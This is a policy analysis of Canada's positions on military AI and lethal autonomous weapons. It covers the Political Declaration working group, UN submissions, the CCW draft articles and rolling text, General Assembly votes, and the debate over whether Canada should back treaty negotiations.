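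Soldiers would train under stress, with exercises that teach them to resist automation bias. The system also needs to be prepared on data that resembles the place where the unit will use it. West's idea of discipline includes obeying orders, but also says that soldiers should refuse unlawful ones and that units should have routine procedures for reporting, investigating and punishing misuse of AI.

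These recommendations explain measures E and G more fully than the Declaration does. Before a Canadian unit could apply them, they would still need numbers and procedures, such as how often to test reviewers and who can order a shutdown.

DND's funding deserves some weight, because the finding that existing law is sufficient suits a department that plans to use AI widely. But West also says, in a conclusion DND could find inconvenient, that the law forbids a commander to rely on a system when it is worse than the available staff at telling civilians from combatants or estimating civilian harm. Conversely, the duty of precaution may require armed forces to use a system that is better than their staff, where feasible.

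### After Washington stopped

The process stopped in 2025, when a new US administration with different priorities took office, and the second conference does not appear to have taken place. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and limits military AI to "any lawful use".

Canada's endorsement did not lapse when the meetings stopped, because the text has no end date. The commitments to implement the measures and continue discussions do not depend on the United States. Canada and Portugal could have kept their group going with any governments still interested, but there is no public sign that they did.

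Canada did raise one of the working group's subjects at the United Nations in 2025. In *Canada’s Views on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a submission to the Secretary-General, the Government of Canada hoped that future resolutions would do more about automation bias and operators' overreliance on AI, the problem that measure G addresses. It also called for accountability and transparency throughout a system's life, but did not mention the Declaration or the working group. The omission is surprising because the Secretary-General was collecting views on how to govern military AI, and Canada had spent the previous year leading international work on the subject.

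Global Affairs Canada did not mention either of them in its October 2025 statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Canada then co-sponsored the resolution that set up the informal exchanges in Geneva, according to Bruun and colleagues. Canada was evidently willing to support talks on military AI that Washington opposed, so loyalty to the United States does not fully explain why the accountability work became less visible.

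REAIM's *Pathways to Action* covers part of the subject in its points on audit trails and accountability gaps, but there is no public evidence that Canada contributed anything to it from the working group.

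## What is Canada's position on autonomous weapons?

Canada opposes "fully autonomous" weapons and wants people to stay involved whenever armed forces use lethal force. It has never said clearly how much involvement it means, and it does not appear to have joined the states calling for negotiations. Its most detailed proposals, made with the United States and other allies, mostly spell out what international humanitarian law already requires.

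### The policy at home

The 2017 defence policy, *Strong, Secure, Engaged*, has one sentence on autonomous weapons, which commits the Canadian Armed Forces to "maintaining appropriate human involvement" in the use of capabilities that can exert lethal force. Project Ploughshares' *More clarity on Canada’s views on military applications of artificial intelligence needed* criticized the policy for neither defining the phrase nor ruling out cases where the appropriate amount would be none. It also quoted Rear Admiral Casper Donovan, who was planning the navy's future ships and saw "clearly a red line" against connecting AI to weapons. Donovan admitted that the navy had never made the line explicit, so it could presumably change without an announcement.

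At that time Canada saw no need for new international rules. It argued that weapons that made decisions on their own were already illegal, according to The Ploughshares Monitor's *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban* (2020). The December 2019 mandate letter reversed this position by instructing Champagne to "advance international efforts to ban the development and use" of fully autonomous weapons. Two months later, Champagne gave a speech on Canada's foreign policy priorities and did not mention these weapons.

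Marc Garneau, the next foreign minister, inherited the instruction, but it seems to have lapsed when Mélanie Joly succeeded him. Project Ploughshares concluded in 2022 that Canada had never carried it out.

The defence department's position lasted longer and became firmer. *For Canada, the march of the killer robots* (Reevely, 2026) reports that the department's AI strategy requires uses of AI involving lethal force to "always retain the human in the loop". A spokesperson explained that a person can challenge biased data and answer for the decision. "In the loop" usually means that someone approves each attack. If the strategy uses the phrase this way, it rules out lethal autonomous weapons for Canada's own forces, which is stricter than anything Canada has proposed for other countries. But it is only a departmental strategy, and a later one could drop the rule.

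### What "fully autonomous" means

Canada explained its position most fully in its 2024 submission to the UN. The submission described fully autonomous weapons as those in which "appropriate human involvement is absent" and said they therefore do not comply with IHL. By this definition they are already unlawful, so a ban would not further restrict a state that follows the law. The practical effect of Canada's opposition depends on how much human involvement counts as appropriate, and Canada proposed that states work this out together as the next step.

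It did state that involvement covers both human judgement and human control, and that commanders are accountable for any force used under their command, whether by a subordinate or a machine. It also stated that a weapon's unpredictability must be low enough for armed forces to manage the risks much as they do with conventional weapons.

Canada said it opposed fully autonomous weapons partly because they would make responsibility for decisions hard to trace. West, however, argues that existing law leaves no accountability gap.

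### Canada's proposals in Geneva

In 2022 Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* to the GGE. It lists 12 good practices for how people and machines should work together, including realistic testing, training and incident investigations. States would only "intend" to implement the principles and practices "as appropriate". Project Ploughshares found it "perhaps disheartening" that Canada backed this paper over one from 23 countries, including Austria and Switzerland, that called for limits on certain types of weapons.

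The same six countries turned much of this material into draft articles in 2023. By 2025, Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had joined them, bringing the number of sponsors to 11, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The 2025 paper (CCW/GGE.1/2025/WP.7) has the same title as the first version. The wording may have changed, but the 2023 text shows the sponsors' approach.

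The *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) first prohibit states from designing an autonomous weapon to target civilians or to carry out attacks that would always cause excessive civilian harm. They also prohibit designing one whose attacks would fall outside the responsibility of its commanders and operators. States may develop only systems whose effects people can anticipate and control to the extent that distinction and proportionality require.

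Most of the other articles concern how forces use these weapons. Suppose an officer wants to send a drone over ten square kilometres of countryside for an hour to find and destroy tanks. The officer must intend to strike military targets, and the drone must tell tanks from tractors reliably enough. Before launching it, the officer should consider relevant information, such as how many civilians are likely to be in the area and how well the drone recognises its targets. The officer also needs to assess possible precautions, such as flying when fewer people are outdoors.

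If the expected civilian harm is not excessive, the officer may launch the drone and let it choose which tanks to hit without anyone approving each strike. Whether relying on the drone is lawful may also depend on the alternatives and "the urgency of the situation", so a unit under attack might be allowed to use a system that would be too risky at a calmer time.

The articles add very little to IHL. The last one states that they neither create legal obligations nor permit anyone to depart from existing ones. Their main value is their detail, because a list of checks to make before launch is more useful to an officer than the word "proportionality" alone. But they set no minimum level of reliability. They also suggest that commanders may need to consider using an autonomous weapon where that could spare civilians, so in some cases they could encourage its use.

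#### Algorithmic bias

In 2024 Canada submitted a paper called "Addressing Bias in Autonomous Weapons" with Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Bias in a weapon could be fatal. For example, a system trained mainly on pictures of young men carrying rifles might treat a young man carrying a shovel as a fighter.

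In its 2024 submission, Canada was concerned about "unintended or intended biases" and wanted the General Assembly to say more about how gender bias can enter a system during development. The Political Declaration, which Canada had endorsed, asks states to minimise only unintended bias, so Canada's concern about intended bias went further.

### How the draft articles compare with the rolling text

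The 2023 draft articles and the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) overlap in many places. They differ mainly in their provisions on human control and in whether they could become binding. The table compares the two, using the rolling text as it stood on 18 December 2025.

| Question | Draft articles | Rolling text |
|---|---|---|
| Which weapons would be prohibited? | Those that forces could never use lawfully; states must not design them | Those that forces could never use lawfully; states must not make, acquire or transfer them, except for training and countermeasures |
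| Must people keep control? | No separate requirement, but forces must operate the weapons within a human chain of command | Yes: "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" |
| What limits apply to a mission? | States should consider limits on targets, duration, area and scale | States should limit targets, duration, area and the number of engagements |
| Would it bind states? | No | Left open |

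The rolling text would place some extra limits on the officer with the drone. The state should cap the number of tanks the drone may attack and make sure it cannot significantly change its mission, for example by starting to hunt trucks, unless a person intervenes. Someone should also be able to deactivate the drone in time, or the drone should be able to disable itself. Nobody would have to approve each strike, so the rolling text would still allow weapons that choose their own targets.

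States disagreed about whether human control is already a legal duty. According to Bruun and colleagues, Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that international humanitarian law (IHL) implicitly requires it, while the United States called it useful guidance for following the law. In March 2026, the American delegation refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella's report for a disarmament group (*CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, 2026).

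Canada's 2024 submission is closer to Austria's view. Canada wrote that weapons able to operate "without a degree of human control and accountability" would not comply with international humanitarian law. This is an important disagreement with the United States, Canada's main partner on the draft articles.

The text changed again in 2026. An ICRC working paper (2026) describes an August version that required LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in the last session, American and Russian representatives deleted or weakened several widely supported provisions. The group then adopted its final report by consensus (United Nations, 2026), so neither Canada nor the states that had weakened the report blocked it.

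### "Meaningful human control where it is required"

Canada made two statements on lethal autonomous weapons systems in late 2025. In the first, delivered at the UN in New York on 23 October, Global Affairs Canada welcomed the progress of the Group of Governmental Experts and repeated that all weapons must comply with international humanitarian law. It did not mention human control or a treaty. It expressed concern about "procedural blockages" in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons but did not suggest moving the talks elsewhere.

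Canada went further in its working paper of 21 November, calling for "ensuring meaningful human control where it is required to uphold" distinction, proportionality and precaution. Canada has now adopted, with a condition, a term that supporters of a treaty have used for years. In 2019, Project Ploughshares was asking why Canada would not endorse the idea.

The condition could mean at least two things. Canada may think that IHL always requires meaningful human control, in which case the condition only gives the reason for requiring it. This reading fits Canada's 2024 submission. Or Canada may think that IHL requires such control only in some situations. A warship's automatic guns, firing at missiles over open sea, put few civilians at risk. West told Reevely that such uses are not very controversial, and that the real worry is attacks in areas where civilians live.

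Even on the second reading, Canada does not say who decides when control is required. Each government's lawyers and commanders would presumably decide, so two countries could accept Canada's wording and still use the same weapon quite differently.

The paper also does not define "meaningful". Giuliani (2026), writing for the campaign group Mines Action Canada, summarises a well-known account by the researchers Roff and Moyes, who call for predictable systems, information that people can trust, someone able to stop the system, and human accountability if something goes wrong. An officer who launches the tank-hunting drone might meet this standard if they can recall it, but probably would not if they lose contact with it. Canada's wording could allow both cases.

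In the paper, Canada was more specific about incendiary weapons than about LAWS. It suggested that states re-examine whether the rules in the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons are still adequate. On LAWS, which have no protocol, Canada praised "incremental progress" and promised to keep working constructively.

### Votes and calls for negotiations

The General Assembly has adopted three resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Canada confirmed that it supported the first, adopted in 2023. The second passed by 166 votes to 3 in December 2024, according to Policy Options (2025), so Canada very probably voted for it too.

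Canada almost certainly voted for the third resolution in December 2025, along with most other states (164 were in favour). Bruun and colleagues do not list it among the six states that voted against, which included the United States, or the seven that abstained. In the resolution, the General Assembly asked CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", so Canada was apparently willing to vote for negotiations as an eventual goal. But it was not among the 21 sponsors named in the draft, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

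Canada was more cautious in Geneva. In September 2025, 42 states declared there that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, but Canada did not join them. The states did not say that the result had to be binding, so joining would not have committed Canada to a treaty. Bruun and colleagues list 17 NATO members among the 42, including France, Germany and Portugal, so belonging to the alliance did not prevent a state from joining. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* criticised Britain for staying out.

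Canada's choice of partners is probably better evidence of its position. All five countries that wrote the 2024 bias paper with Canada were among the 42, but none of the other ten sponsors of the 2025 draft articles were.

According to Varella, more than 70 states supported negotiations by the end of the March 2026 session, partly because a group of African states had joined. Canada does not seem to have been among the supporters, since critics were still urging it to take a side that July. It also did not sponsor the proposal that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted in October. According to Løvold, these states wanted 25 days of talks in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end.

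The review conference in November instead extended the talks to 2028 without committing to binding rules. The Associated Press's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language. The final decision needed consensus and Canada did not block it, but it is unclear whether Canada supported the seven countries' proposal.

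### Should Canada back a treaty?

In July 2026 the legal scholar Craig Martin argued that Canada should end its "studied ambiguity" and support negotiations on the rolling text. His *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons* says that Canada has spoken in favour of a ban and contributed to the GGE, but has avoided concrete support for negotiating binding rules and has not meaningfully restricted military AI at home. He called the ambiguity understandable but thought circumstances had changed.

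Part of the case was about timing. The GGE's mandate was about to expire, more than half of the CCW's parties wanted to negotiate, and armed forces had arguably already used weapons with very little human supervision in Gaza, Libya, Ukraine and Iran. Many people saw the November conference as the CCW's last chance to agree on significant limits. The extension to 2028 weakens the deadline argument, but two more years of talks will have other drawbacks if the technology keeps advancing.

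Martin also argued that the rolling text closely matches Canada's stated goals of meaningful human control and compliance with IHL. The comparison above largely supports this. But if the text mostly restates rules that Canada already accepts, a government can reasonably ask why it needs a treaty. One answer is that a binding text could turn practical limits, such as those on the area and duration of a mission, into duties. The elements from the September session are weaker than the text Martin was recommending, so Canada would now have to help restore some of what was lost.

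Campaigners have criticised Canada for longer and more sharply. Project Ploughshares reported that Canadian diplomats seemed to miss most of an informal CCW session in April 2022 and made only vague statements when they did take part. That complaint now looks dated, since Canada has co-written several papers and DND invited delegates to a briefing it held with SIPRI (2026) on buying military AI responsibly. Campaigners still criticise what Canada wants from the talks.

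Mines Action Canada told the GGE that the ambition of the 2019 mandate letter was "not being matched" in the CCW. It wanted a treaty with a general duty to maintain meaningful human control, a ban on the weapons that raise the most serious moral or legal problems, and rules for the rest. It answered states that want to agree on a definition of LAWS first by pointing out that states successfully negotiated the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers without defining a laser weapon. In September 2025 Mines Action Canada supported the call from the 42 states and left open whether negotiations should take place in the CCW or elsewhere.

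The opposing argument is that IHL already covers these weapons. The United States told the UN in 2024 that existing law provides the necessary prohibitions and regulations, and that states should explain how it applies to LAWS. This argument has some merit. Attacking civilians is illegal with any weapon, and a new treaty would not make a reckless commander more careful. A detailed treaty might also restrict systems that turn out to be safer for civilians than the alternatives. But even West, who thinks existing law is adequate for holding people accountable, told Reevely that public pressure would probably lead to an international agreement eventually, most likely after a catastrophe.

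Canada has come close to this view without fully adopting it. In 2024 it acknowledged that a binding instrument was one option but wrote that it was "unclear at this stage what gaps" such an instrument would fill. That is the clearest public reason Canada has given for holding back. It does not appear to have explained why it stayed out of the group of 42.

One such gap is whether IHL requires human control. Canada thinks it requires some degree of control, while the United States denies that control is a legal requirement. If close allies read the same law so differently, it is hard to argue that the law is already clear enough. A treaty could settle the question for the states that joined.

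A treaty on autonomous weapons would not bind the United States if Washington stayed out, and Canadian forces might then have to work with American units under looser rules. Project Ploughshares thinks Canada's ambiguity is partly due to the position of its allies, especially the United States. One of its researchers, Branka Marijan, told a parliamentary committee that Canada needed to be more precise about working with allies that may use autonomous weapons, according to openparliament.ca. Canada has faced this difficulty before, having led the talks that produced the 1997 landmine treaty, which the United States has never joined.
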